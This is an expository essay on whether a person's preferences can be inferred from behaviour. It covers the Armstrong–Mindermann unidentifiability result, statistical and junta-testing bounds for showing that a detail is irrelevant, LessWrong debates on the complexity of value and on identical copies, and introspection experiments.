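Less peculiar planners raise the same problem. Suppose that whenever two flats are otherwise the same, the tenant takes the one with steel handles. She may choose steel because she prefers it, or out of habit without preferring it. Suppose instead that handles never affect her choices. She may not care about them, or she may care but never think to look at them until she has signed the lease. The observer cannot decide between these explanations by watching her for longer, because he already knows everything she would do.

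When several explanations fit the same data, researchers usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. They describe absurd pairs that are about as simple as any pair can be. In one, the tenant's reward is always zero and her planner is just her policy. In another, her reward is 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.

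The absurd pairs are so simple because each needs at most a few more lines of code than the shortest program for any pair that fits her behaviour. Applying the shortest pair's planner to its reward function gives her policy, and the extra lines turn that policy into either of the absurd pairs. This holds at least in programming languages that can express such basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that complexity measures that also count running time do not solve the problem.

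The pair with zero reward is a particular problem for the question about handles, because a reward function that is zero everywhere ignores every detail. An observer who relied on simplicity could conclude that the tenant does not care about handles, but also that she does not care about the rent or a fire in the building.

If a sensible pair (p, R) fits the tenant's behaviour, so does the reward function −R paired with a planner that reverses the sign and then does what p does. The second pair takes hardly any extra code, so simplicity does not distinguish between a person who pursues what she wants and one who wants the opposite and systematically fails to get it. An assistant who chose the wrong pair could do her a lot of harm. But the choice between these two pairs does not affect the conclusion about whether she ignores handles, since two flats that tie under R also tie under −R.

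Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that any sensible pair is *more* complex than the absurd ones. A sensible pair has to specify a person's biases exactly. For example, one experiment found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures and within one person over time. And people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour.

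These arguments are much weaker than the proof of the theorem. A sensible pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the tenant's behaviour, because that behaviour is complex too. Physicists have not found a complete set of laws either, but few people conclude that the true laws would take longer to write down than a list of everything that has ever happened. The argument about mirror images does not need the conjecture, because even if the sensible pair is the simplest of all, its mirror image is almost as simple.

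More evidence of the same kind would not help. Armstrong's shorter article *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains that two preferences that predict the same behaviour keep the same relative probability, whatever the person does. Armstrong compares them to general relativity and a theory on which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. A physicist can use either theory because the predictions are the same, but someone acting on the tenant's behalf needs to know which preference she has. In the discussion below the article, a reader gives the example of a coffee drinker who might want the coffee, or might want to give it up but be unable to wake up without it. A helper should act differently in each case.

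The observer needs a *normative assumption*. Armstrong and Mindermann use this term for a belief about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational, that cannot come from observation alone. People already make such assumptions, since they often agree about what somebody else wants and where she is being irrational. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong suggests that this agreement comes from empathy, in that people understand others by treating them as similar to themselves.

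Suppose the letting agent assumes that the tenant notices every feature in a listing and then takes the flat she prefers. If handles never affect her choices, he can conclude that her preference ignores them. If he assumes instead that she overlooks small features unless someone mentions them, he can draw that conclusion only from choices in which someone mentioned the handles. Even a slightly wrong assumption can badly distort the conclusion. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) reports that estimates of what people want can be highly brittle when the assumed model of their decisions does not match how they decide.

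Even a correct model of her decisions may not be enough. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) deals with agents whose way of choosing is known and close to optimal, and sets out a theorem about which reward functions lead to the same behaviour. One can add to the reward any term of the form

Φ(s) − β·E[Φ(s′)],

where s is the present situation, s′ is the next one, β is a number below 1 that discounts the future, E stands for the expected value, and Φ is any bounded function of the situation. At each step the agent receives Φ for where it is and pays back the discounted amount it expects to receive at the next step. Over time these payments cancel on average, except for the value of Φ at the start.

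Suppose Φ is lower for flats with brass handles. A tenant who starts in such a flat is worse off by a fixed amount whatever she does next, so an observer can't detect the difference from her later behaviour. He could detect it by offering her a choice of flat beforehand. Otherwise he would need a further assumption, such as that her reward depends only on her situation and not on her action, and even that would be enough only in some environments.

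Armstrong goes further and concludes that a person's preference is an interpretation somebody adopts for a purpose, not a fact about the person. A reader called Veedrac objects that preferring a happy life to one of pure agony is as much a fact as anything else. He compares preference with temperature. People can assign numbers to temperatures in many ways, even giving hotter things lower numbers, but some things really are hotter than others. The theorem is compatible with both views, because it shows that behaviour does not establish what the tenant prefers, and she may have evidence of other kinds.

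Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of what that evidence might be. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, kings and tens. She can lose only if Bob holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, though he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. Her action is the same in both cases, but someone who could read the algorithm in her head would see whether it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad. The reader would also need to know what each part of the algorithm represents, since the parts of a brain are not labelled.

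Introspection might give the tenant a partial view of her own algorithm. She may be able to tell whether she looked at the handles and dismissed them or never thought about them. Her behaviour could be the same either way, so even a perfect record of her choices would lack this information.

### A limited number of comparisons

Leave those difficulties aside for now, and suppose that the tenant's comparisons always match her ranking but that she has time for only so many. As before, a single strict preference would refute her claim about the handles, while ties leave open the contexts she has not tried. (A context is one setting of all the other features.)

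Ties can still put an upper bound on how often the handles matter. Suppose she picks 300 contexts at random, compares steel with brass in each, and finds 300 ties. If handles mattered in a share p of all contexts, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is just under 1%. The 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the bound after m ties is 3/m, so she would need about three million ties to bring it down to one context in a million.

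The bound does not depend on the number of possible contexts, so 300 comparisons give the same bound whether a flat has 40 details or 400. But 1% of the contexts in the 40-detail example is more than five billion pairs of flats.

The 95% describes how well the method works. If handles matter in more than 1% of contexts, a random sample of 300 will reveal a difference at least 95% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that handles matter in fewer than 1% of contexts. The bound also depends on choosing contexts at random, but the flats the tenant has seen were all in her price range and probably in one city. If she notices a real difference only half the time, the bound doubles to about 2%.

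The bound also does not account for how *much* the handles matter in the remaining contexts. A handle that jams during a fire matters in very few contexts, but in those it may matter more than everything else about the flat.

To get a probability that her preference ignores handles, the tenant needs two more things: a prior probability a that it does, and a rival hypothesis about how often handles matter if it does not. Let the rival hypothesis be that they matter in a share f of contexts. By Bayes' rule, after m ties in randomly chosen contexts the probability that her preference ignores handles is

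a / (a + (1 − a)(1 − f)ᵐ).

One rival hypothesis is that handles matter in 2% of contexts. In that case, 100 comparisons will all be ties about 13% of the time. Observing 100 ties therefore raises the probability that handles never matter from 50% to about 88%, or from 1% to about 7%. The ties multiply the odds by about 7.5 in both cases, so the results differ because the priors do. Which prior is reasonable depends on how much detail one should expect a preference to have. The table shows results for some other cases.

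| Share of contexts in which handles matter, if they matter at all | Ties | Result from a prior of 50% | Result from a prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 88% | 7% |
| 2% | 300 | 99.8% | 81% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 52% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 57% | 1.3% |

With enough ties, even a sceptic will give up the hypothesis that handles matter in 2% of contexts. Ties are weaker evidence against the hypotheses in the lower rows. Someone who suspects that handles matter in one context in a thousand has hardly any reason to change her mind after 300 ties, because she already expected nearly every comparison to be a tie.

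People's answers are also noisy, so researchers often have to work with measurements instead of exact ties. For example, they might ask the tenant how much rent she would pay for each of many flats, once with steel handles and once with brass. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data are strong evidence against the hypothesis that the average difference in rent is zero. If they are not, the difference may be zero, or the study may have been too small to detect it.

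Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Researchers choose a margin, the smallest difference they would consider important, say €5 a month. They then assume that the true average difference is at least that large, in either direction, and look for evidence against this assumption. They can reject it if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −€5 and €5. This is the same as running two tests at the 5% level, one against a large positive difference and one against a large negative one. Drug regulators use a similar method to decide whether a generic medicine reaches the bloodstream in nearly the same amount as the original.

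Suppose the average difference is €0.40, with a standard error of €1.20. The 90% interval runs from about −€1.60 to €2.40, so the researchers can conclude that the average difference is smaller than €5. If the standard error had been €6, the interval would have run from about −€9.50 to €10.30, and they could not have concluded this. An ordinary test finds no significant difference in either case, so "no significant difference" is poor evidence that a detail doesn't matter.

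A successful equivalence test does not show that a preference ignores handles. The difference could be €2, which the researchers consider unimportant but which is not zero. It could also be an average of opposite effects in old and new kitchens, which can cancel out in this test as they can in a single fitted weight. To detect those effects, the researchers would have to test the two kinds of kitchen separately.

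### Testing many details at once

The tenant might say that she cares only about five features of a flat: its rent, commute, size, kitchen and noise. She is then claiming that the other 35 of the 40 details make no difference. Computer scientists call a function that depends on at most k of its inputs a *k-junta*, so if she is right, her utility function is a 5-junta.

Blais (2009), in *Testing Juntas Nearly Optimally*, gives an efficient way to test such claims. A *query* asks for the value of the function at one input of the tester's choosing, such as the tenant's utility for one imaginary flat. A function is *ε-far* from being a k-junta if every k-junta differs from it on at least a share ε of inputs. The test always accepts a k-junta, and it rejects a function that is ε-far from one with probability at least 2/3. The number of queries it needs is at most a constant times

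k/ε + k log k.

The formula does not depend on the total number of details, so adding a thousand more irrelevant features to each flat would not raise the limit. Other researchers had already shown that any such test needs a number of queries at least proportional to k, so there is little room for improvement.

The test works by finding details that matter and counting them. Suppose the tenant values two flats differently, and the flats differ in 16 details. At least one of the 16 must matter to her. The tester makes up a third flat by changing eight of the 16 details in the first flat to match the second. If she values the third flat differently from the first, one of those eight details matters. If she values it the same as the first, she must value it differently from the second, so one of the other eight matters. The tester keeps halving the details, and after four made-up flats only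 one is left, which must matter to her.

In each round, the tester generates a random flat, holds fixed the details that it has already found to matter, and draws all the others again at random. If the value changes, it searches by halving for a detail that was responsible and adds it to the list. It rejects the claim as soon as the list has more than k entries, and it accepts if that has not happened after 12(k + 1)/ε rounds. (When there are a great many details, it first sorts them randomly into groups and searches for groups that matter, which keeps the halving short.)

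For the tenant's claim about five features, with ε at 1%, the test takes at most 7,200 rounds and about 14,400 queries, plus a few dozen for the halving. The flat-picking program could answer these in a moment, even though there are more than a trillion possible flats. To make a wrong acceptance less likely, the tester can run the test three times and reject if any run rejects. A function that is ε-far then passes with probability at most 1 in 27.

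The test uses only whether two values are equal, so the tenant could answer its queries by saying which pairs of flats are tied. She could not manage 14,400 queries, but she could still change many details together. Blais defines the *influence* of a group of details as the probability that the value changes when those details are redrawn at random and the rest stay fixed. If the tenant holds her five features fixed, redraws the other 35 details in 300 random flats and finds 300 ties, the 95% upper bound on the group's influence is about 1%. A group's influence is never smaller than that of any detail in it, so the same bound applies to each of the 35 details, including the handles. If steel and brass are equally likely, redrawing the handles leaves them unchanged half the time, so an influence of 1% means that they matter in 2% of contexts.

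The test tolerates rare exceptions. Blais points out in *Testing Juntas*, a short overview, that a tester may give either answer when a function is not a k-junta but is ε-close to one. Suppose that handles matter to the tenant in just one of the 2³⁹ possible contexts and that otherwise she cares only about her five features. Her utility function is then not a 5-junta, but the test will almost certainly accept it. If the test rejects her claim, however, that proves more than five details matter, because the tester has found a pair of flats for each detail showing that it matters.

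A tolerant test is guaranteed to accept whenever the exceptions are rare enough, so a few odd cases can't cause a rejection. Tolerant testing is much harder, though. Chen and Patel (2023), in *New Lower Bounds for Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing*, prove that the number of queries it needs can grow faster than any fixed power of k, even if the tester chooses each query based on earlier answers.

Blais's theorem covers functions with finitely many possible values and assumes that the details vary independently. Neither condition fits flats perfectly, because utilities can be any real numbers and brass handles are probably more common in old buildings. *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals* (2026) describes a test for real-valued functions that needs only slightly more queries, and other researchers have since found tests for details that vary together, which need a similar number of queries.

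Having to rely on flats that happen to be on the market is a greater handicap. Beretta, Harms and Koch (2025), in *Feature Selection and Junta Testing are Statistically Equivalent*, study this situation with the example of a doctor who wants to know which parts of a medical record are relevant to a disease and cannot make up patients to find out. The obvious method is to check every set of k details and rule out a set whenever two examples agree on all of it but have different outcomes. They prove that when the examples are random, no other method needs fewer of them, up to a constant factor. If two flats have the same rent, commute, size, kitchen and noise, but the tenant prefers one, then something else matters to her, though not necessarily the handles.

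For n details in all, the number of random examples required is proportional to

(1/ε) × (√(2ᵏ log C(n, k)) + log C(n, k)),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k details out of n. Because of the 2ᵏ under the square root, the requirement roughly doubles with every two details that matter. With 40 details, of which 20 matter, and ε at 1%, the formula gives more than half a million examples if one ignores the constant factors, whereas the formula for chosen queries gives about two thousand. Beretta and colleagues also prove that finding out *which* details matter takes no more random examples, again up to a constant factor, than finding out whether at most k of them do.

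The tenant may have an advantage over the letting agent, who has records only of the flats the tenant has viewed. The tenant can imagine any flat she likes, change one detail or 35 of them, and ask herself whether she would still rank it the same. But her answers are useful only if she would rank real flats the same way.

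## Whether to expect detailed preferences before looking at the evidence

If two tenants start with different priors, the same 100 ties can leave one fairly sure that handles never matter to her and the other still doubtful. Between 2009 and 2011, people on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, argued about what someone should expect before making any comparisons. Some hoped to build an AI that would act on human preferences, and they wanted to know whether anyone could write those preferences down by hand. Vladimir Nesov thought preferences were likely to contain a lot of detail. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, doubted that anyone had a good argument for this.

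### Complexity, fragility and detail

Nesov drew on two theses of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder. According to the *complexity of value* thesis, human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so no short list of rules captures them. Yudkowsky argues that this complexity came from evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, but our ancestors could not have worked out what to eat or whom to trust from that single aim, so they evolved many separate drives. As a result, people now care about food, friendship and novelty for their own sake.

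*Rationality Reading Group* (2016), a study guide to Yudkowsky's essays, summarises the *fragility of value* thesis as the claim that the future could be almost worthless if an AI did not inherit human values reliably and in detail. Boredom is a standard example of one of these values whose omission could do this. An AI that knew everything people enjoy, but not that they tire of repetition, might find the best possible experience and play it to them for ever.

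Neither thesis specifies how many details a preference takes into account. One participant in the debate pointed out that valuing just a few things can be complex if the exchange rates between them are irregular. A tenant might care only about size and commute, but the extra commuting time she would accept for one more square metre might vary unpredictably with each metre added. Her preference would take pages to write down, even though it ignores the handles. Another tenant might want as many as possible of 40 listed features, including the handles. Her preference would depend on all 40 but could be written in one line.

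Fragility depends on how values combine. If ten equally important goods add up, losing one removes a tenth of the total value. If they multiply, losing one removes all of it, as when a flat has a lovely kitchen but no running water. Multiplication gives the tenant no reason to think that handles matter to her, but it means that wrongly crossing a good off her list does more harm.

### The argument that simple preferences are rare

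In 2010 Nesov wrote that he found Yudkowsky's theses convincing and had reached a similar view from the opposite direction. He called this view the "preference is detailed" conjecture and thought it followed from the nature of preference in general. At the time, he treated a preference as a ranking of an agent's strategies, where a strategy specifies how the agent would respond to anything it might observe. Such a ranking covers so many possibilities that it would be surprising if a short description fitted it.

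Nesov argued for this more fully in 2011, after Wei Dai asked what reason there was to think that human values are complex. He said that only a few of all the values an agent could have are simple. For humans to have one of those few, something would have had to build them cleanly, with an explicit goal in charge of everything else. But humans have accidental complexity everywhere, and their brains hold a lot of data. He compared expecting all that data to reduce to a simple summary with expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner and arrange itself on a grid.

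Nesov called this an *antiprediction*, meaning a claim that sounds bold but amounts to not singling out an improbable possibility. He thought nobody should start out believing that values are simple, any more than they should start out believing that the future ought to contain an exact replica of Nesov as he was in 1995.

For example, suppose that flats have ten yes-or-no details, one of which is the type of handle, and that the tenant only sorts flats into acceptable and unacceptable. There are 1,024 possible flats and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to sort them. These flats form 512 pairs that differ only in their handles, and to ignore the handles she must sort both flats in each pair the same way. Only 2⁵¹² ways of sorting do that. If every way of sorting is equally likely, the probability that she ignores the handles is 1 in 2⁵¹², which is practically zero.

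But nobody should accept that prior. Each tie the tenant finds only doubles the probability that the handles never matter to her, so after 500 ties in 500 comparisons it is still 1 in 4,096. She would still expect the handles to matter in half of the 12 remaining pairs, because she would have learned nothing about those pairs from the first 500. Anyone who wants to learn from experience has to give extra weight to regular patterns, and ignoring a feature is a very regular one.

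Nesov anticipated an appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely, and answered that it does not favour this kind of simplicity. He has a point, since the simplest explanation of a person still has to fit a complicated brain. Another participant added that the usual arguments for Occam's razor apply to facts, not values. That seems right about which values to adopt, but whether the tenant's ranking ignores handles is a fact about her, so the razor applies to it.

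The amount of data in a person also limits how irregular her preferences can be. One participant put the compressed human genome at about 70 megabytes, as a first estimate of how complex human values are. That is enough to store a separate, arbitrary verdict on every flat that 29 yes-or-no details can describe. With 40 details, it would cover only about one flat in 2,000, and verdicts on the rest would have to follow some rule, though the rule could still take every detail into account. The figure is very rough because people also learn preferences after birth, but a brain's storage is finite too.

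*A single principle related to many alignment subproblems*, a later proposal for keeping AI systems from damaging what people value, gives a possible reason to expect less detail. It assumes that human values are limited by what humans can comprehend and bring about. If so, the tenant probably has no preference about the arrangement of atoms inside a handle if it looks, feels and works the same either way. The assumption gives no reason to think she is indifferent between brass and steel, because she can comprehend that difference. A critic of the proposal doubts that values are simple enough for a pattern found in familiar cases to hold in very unfamiliar ones.

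### Whether all that data is relevant

Wei Dai replied that much of the brain's complexity may have nothing to do with preference. Some people with Tourette syndrome swear involuntarily, and some people become addicted to gambling more easily than others. A full description of the brain would include both facts, but it would be odd to conclude that the person swearing has a preference for swearing. Wei Dai thought Nesov needed a further argument that a substantial part of the complexity is relevant to preference, even for people who would disown it on reflection.

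Nesov answered that something must be relevant, and that the brain is the most likely place to look because it makes the decisions. Another participant asked why anyone should assume that simplicity is rare, given that much of mathematics is simple. Someone would have to show that minds are not simple too. I think Nesov's point about construction supports his view. A chess program may have many thousands of lines of code and still have the simple goal of winning, but its programmers designed it to pursue that goal, and nobody designed humans that way.

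Participants also disagreed about what failed searches for a simple rule show. Clever people have long looked for one without success, which is some evidence that none exists. Wei Dai considered this weak evidence, because even the rules simple enough to write by hand are so numerous that people have tried hardly any.

Even if Nesov is right that human preferences as a whole are complex, the tenant cannot infer much from that about whether she cares about handles. If she cares about 200 of a flat's million features, her preference is complicated, but there is a 99.98% chance that she ignores a feature picked at random. Handles are much more likely to matter to her than a random feature such as the boiler's serial number, because she would touch them every day.

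A better prior for her would come from similar details. Suppose she has dismissed 20 fittings, such as taps and light switches, as unimportant, and after living with them found that six mattered to her. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary case of each kind, gives a probability of 15/22, or about 68%, that the next fitting she dismisses does not matter. This estimate is crude, and it counts a fitting as irrelevant if she failed to notice that it mattered. But it is based on something she knows about herself, and it is far from both 1 in 2⁵¹² and certainty.

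### Whether reflection would remove the detail

Wei Dai's main objection in 2011 was about reflective preferences, the ones people would hold after enough reflection to resolve conflicts between their principles and their judgements about particular cases. Evolution may explain why people start with a jumble of drives, but they might not keep it after that much reflection. Dai drew on essays by the blogger Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, which distinguish the goals people endorse from things they merely tend to do.

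Boredom was one of his examples. He feels it, but he saw no clear reason to turn it into a preference, and he sometimes wishes he got bored less easily. When he asked himself what would be wrong with a future in which everyone enjoyed the same thing over and over, he found an aversion to things that are too easy. He suspected that it came from wanting to look like someone who enjoys a challenge, which did not seem a good basis for his real preferences.

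Wei Dai then suggested that people have to *create* preferences out of their intuitions, and so need a reason for each thing they include. This reverses the burden of proof implied by talk of keeping or discarding a value, which treats people as if they had a complete ranking and might delete parts of it. On his view, the tenant ignores handles until she finds a reason to care about them, rather than caring about them until reflection removes the concern.

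Other participants thought a lot would survive. One doubted that most people would agree to lose boredom, sympathy for others or the wish that no outside agent shape their lives too much. Another argued that many values are self-preserving, since a person who wants to protect her family also wants to keep wanting that. A critic replied that beliefs can be self-preserving too, and that this is no reason to keep them.

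The result of reflection may also depend on where someone starts. A person who starts out resisting any simplification of her values will probably end up with more values than a person who starts out open to it. Wei Dai agreed, and thought that people could diverge in this way just by thinking. Several participants doubted that reflection leads to any single end point. If they are right, whether the tenant's reflective preference would ignore handles may have no answer until she says how she would reflect.

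Even successful reflection may only reorder a person's priorities. One participant did not disapprove of reading funny websites but had a stronger desire to write a novel, and still welcomed the websites on days when the novel was going well. A low-priority desire can still decide between options that are otherwise equal, so the tenant's preference can still depend on the handles after she moves them to the bottom of her list.

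Some detailed preferences are also hard to get rid of by reflecting on them. Another participant observed that whether food is tasty depends on its fat, salt, texture and temperature, on the weather and on what one has eaten that week. Someone who decides that taste is unimportant will still like some meals more than others for these reasons, as long as she has a human body.

### Trading everything for one simple good

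In the 2010 exchange, Nesov faced a different objection, which accepts that human values are complex. Someone could have all of these values but still be willing to give up every other goal to fill the universe with "orgasmium", the forum's word for matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. An AI with that one simple goal would give her what she most wants. The objector asked how anyone knows that people are not like this.

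Nesov replied that a simplified preference is a compromise, and that people would need a way to tell whether a given compromise was good. He could not see how they would do that without first having something more precise than human moral judgement. In the later debate he stressed that complex values of low importance are still complex values.

The same holds for details. Suppose the tenant would give up anything else for a garden, but prefers steel handles when the gardens are equally good. Her preference is sensitive to handles, but a friend choosing a flat for her would do well by looking only at gardens. So the objection gives a reason to ignore a detail when acting for someone, but it doesn't show that that person's preference ignores the detail.

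### Missing intuitions

Some participants hoped to avoid this complexity by adopting a simple moral theory such as utilitarianism, which tells people to produce as much welfare as possible. One participant objected that even this theory leaves many choices open. Its followers have to decide whether to maximise total or average welfare, how to compare infinite worlds, and whether two identical minds count twice. They also have to decide what counts as pleasure, and whether a program's pleasure matters ten times as much when the number recording it is ten times larger.

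Getting even one of these choices wrong can change what the theory recommends. Someone with an independent 80% chance of getting each of ten such choices right has an 11% chance of getting them all right.

Wei Dai asked whether a person with no intuitions about one of these choices could reasonably take that as a sign of indifference rather than uncertainty. If people create their preferences from their intuitions, as he had suggested, a person without intuitions has nothing to create a preference from. But that could leave their preferences incomplete instead of making them indifferent.

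Someone who is unsure of her preference should also act differently from someone who is indifferent. Suppose the tenant thinks there is a 60% chance that the handles make no difference to her, a 20% chance that steel is worth €10 a month more to her than brass, and a 20% chance that brass is worth €10 a month more than steel. The expected difference is zero, so if she has to choose today, either will do. But if she takes steel, she has a 20% chance of losing €10 a month, so she should be willing to pay up to €2 a month to find out her preference first. She should also prefer a lease that lets her change the handles later. If she knew she was indifferent, she would have no reason to want either the information or the option to change.

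A missing intuition is good evidence that a person has no preference only if the person would probably have noticed a preference if they had one. That is plausible for ordinary door handles, but less plausible for infinite worlds, which nobody has practice comparing.

Nesov added that when people can't find an answer, they can only place bets or make plans that depend on what it turns out to be. Even if their values are simple, their knowledge of those values is complicated and confused, and it is all they can pass on to an AI. Wei Dai thought the distinction between people's values and their knowledge of them still mattered for deciding what to work on. If the values may be simple, people might work them out within a few decades and write them down themselves.

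### One hundred identical copies

Copying a mind is another thing that nobody has practised. In 2009, in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai imagined a powerful being called Omega telling everyone that they live in a simulation. A hundred identical copies of it are running in different places. The copies never communicate, but they all began with the same code and data, and they will stay in step until the end of the universe. The organisation that runs them has almost no money left, and Omega lets you choose what it does:

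- **Option A:** keep one copy running for certain and shut down the other 99.
- **Option B:** gamble the remaining money, with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 copies and a 99% chance of losing them all.

The expected number of surviving copies is one in either case, so the organisation, which follows a version of utilitarianism, is indifferent. Wei Dai prefers A and guesses that most people would too. His reason is that extra identical copies of him add little value as long as one survives. He also sees little value in a universe that a misguided AI has filled with copies of a single happy mind.

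Someone who chooses A may still care how many copies there are. Let v(n) be the value she places on having n copies, with v(0) = 0. If she maximises expected value, she prefers A whenever v(1) is greater than 0.01 × v(100), that is, whenever 100 copies are worth less than 100 times as much to her as one. The table compares four possibilities, with the value of one copy set at 1.

| Value of n copies | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
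|---|---|---|---|
| n | 1 | 1 | Either |
| n⁰·⁹⁹ | 1 | 0.955 | A |
| √n | 1 | 0.1 | A |
| 1 for any n above zero | 1 | 0.01 | A |

Only the last row describes someone who ignores the number of copies once there is at least one. In the second row, a hundred copies are worth more than 95 times as much as one, and she still chooses A.

One commenter on Wei Dai's post suggested risk aversion as an alternative explanation. Another replied that this does not explain much by itself. People avoid risks with money because their first $100 does more for them than their last $100, so the explanation still needs a reason why further copies are also worth less. That reply is fair if risk aversion is just diminishing value, as in the table. But the philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory on which people may also care about risk directly, by giving a 1% chance of a better result less than 1% of the weight.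 Someone who does this can value every copy equally and still choose A.

Someone could also choose A as a precaution. Each copy has a 1% chance of surviving under either option, but only A guarantees that some copy does. A commenter who found it very intuitive that 100 copies have 100 times as much experience argued that even if you are 99% sure this guarantee is worthless, you lose nothing by choosing A. This commenter believes that the number of copies matters, but still recommends the option that supposedly shows it doesn't.

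*Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life?* removes the risk. It compares running one simulation of a person for 100 years with running two identical simulations for the same time. The question is whether the second simulation is worth paying for. If a person would not pay even a cent for it, that is better evidence that she ignores the number of simulations than choosing A would be. She might still care about the number in other circumstances.

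Pain is an obvious case to test. Nick Bostrom, whose work several commenters discussed, finds it implausible that torturing someone would be less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state exists elsewhere. On his view, two identical brains in pain contain twice as much pain as one. One commenter disagreed and saw two synchronised copies as a single individual in two places. But anyone who shares Bostrom's reaction to pain cares how many copies there are, whatever she thinks about extra copies of a pleasant life.

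Slight differences between the copies may also change the answer. One commenter proposed measuring the difference between two copies as a number D and counting the pair as 1 + D people, up to a maximum of two. Under this proposal, a second copy adds nothing only if it is identical to the first.

*The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* considers the view that nobody can define how many physical copies of an experience there are, so the number cannot matter. If that is right, the number is not even a detail that could vary. The post finds a tension between this view and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. It illustrates the problem with a simpler physics in which one outcome is twice as likely as another because twice as many otherwise identical copies experience it. Someone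 there who ignored the number of copies would seem to have no reason to care which outcome was more likely. Wei Dai had noticed a related difficulty. If surviving copies elsewhere were all that mattered, people should not much mind dying as long as they lived on in other branches, but they clearly do.

One commenter pointed out that the intuition evolved in a world where nobody could copy people, so it may not be reliable here. He then supposed that somebody else was certain to keep another 50 copies running, and found indifference between A and B more reasonable. This variant tests the effect of the fear of losing everyone by guaranteeing that some copies survive, but it does not show whether the number of copies matters. A person who values each copy equally will be indifferent, because the expected total is 51 under either option, and so will a person who cares only that at least one copy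 survives.

Some readers never had the intuition. One told Wei Dai to speak for himself, and he replied that most commenters seemed to prefer A. However, people who comment on a philosophical puzzle are not a random sample. Another reader, commenting 13 years later, thought that B was obviously right. This reader found the certain death of 99 people more horrible than a gamble that might save everyone, and thought it nobler for all the copies to face the risk together. That reaction concerns how the deaths come about as much as how many there are.

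In his own response, Nesov applied his conjecture. He suspected that people's preferences about copies are whatever they actually are, "which is a lot of irreducible data", and that trying to guess their content was as useful as looking for animals shaped like continents. He wanted to work out how an AI could take on people's preferences directly. Wei Dai asked how anyone would know that a subtle bug in the method had not corrupted those preferences. He also pointed out that people would still have to decide what to do if such an AI proved impossible.

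### Which details of a person affect her preference

Later in the same exchange, Wei Dai asked whose preferences would be simple enough to test such a method on, and suggested those of a hydrogen atom or a microbe. Nesov answered that an atom might be no simpler than a person, because closer study keeps revealing more detail. But he made an exception for humans. He thought people could confidently assume that most of a person's subatomic detail, where it has no large-scale effects, makes no interesting difference to her preference.

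This does not conflict with his conjecture, which is about how many features of an outcome a preference takes into account, not about which details of the brain the preference depends on.

The tenant cannot check the assumption by introspection, because she would feel nothing when an electron moved even if the movement altered her ranking of some flat she has never thought about. Physics gives her better evidence. At body temperature, the water molecules in her brain move at several hundred metres per second and constantly collide, so their exact arrangement never lasts. If she ranks flats today much as she did last week, her ranking cannot depend on that arrangement.

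A person's choices might depend on microscopic physical detail. When she is almost evenly torn between two flats, a few molecules could conceivably affect whether a nerve cell fires, and so which flat she names. A tiny event early in life, such as a mutation in one cell, could also have large effects on the brain she ends up with. Nesov excludes these cases by restricting his assumption to detail without large-scale effects. The restriction also makes his assumption easier to accept, because such detail cannot change anything she does. He still has to assume that her preference is not itself a matter of subatomic detail that never affects her behaviour, but few people would think that it is.

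His counterexample was a person running on a *femtocomputer*, a hypothetical computer whose working parts are about the size of an atomic nucleus. The position of a single particle in it could store part of a number that the program uses to compare brass with steel. Moving that particle could then reverse the person's ranking of the handles, although before the move she might want exactly the same things as a tenant with an ordinary brain.

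## Experiments that compare people's reports with what moved their choices

Psychologists can check claims like the tenant's without relying on introspection. They vary a detail, see whether people's choices change with it, and ask the same people whether it influenced them. If the choices change and everyone denies that the detail influenced them, some of the denials are false.

### Identical stockings

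In the best-known experiment of this kind, described in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. A scent meant to influence the choice failed to do so, but people favoured the pairs on the right. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, gives the shares from left to right as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked directly whether position could have affected it, virtually everyone said no.

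The percentages correspond to 6, 9, 16 and 21 people. If position had no effect, about 13 people should have chosen each pair, and an imbalance this large would occur less than 2% of the time. 11 fewer people than expected chose the two left-hand pairs, so position probably changed the answers of at least about 11 people. The other 41 may have been right to deny that position affected them, and nobody can tell from the data which people were wrong.

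Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, repeat an objection that other psychologists first made in 1978. The shoppers examined the stockings one at a time from left to right. If a shopper compares each pair with the one before and switches whenever the new pair is no worse, she will end up with the last of several identical pairs, and she is right to say that she judged by quality. Position mattered only because it set the order. They compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that person's choice. To show that the shoppers were mistaken, the interviewers would have had to ask whether they had compared the pairs in order.

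This rule can't be the whole explanation, because anyone who followed it strictly would have chosen the rightmost pair, and 60% of the shoppers did not. But a tendency to follow it would be enough to produce the pattern. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish.

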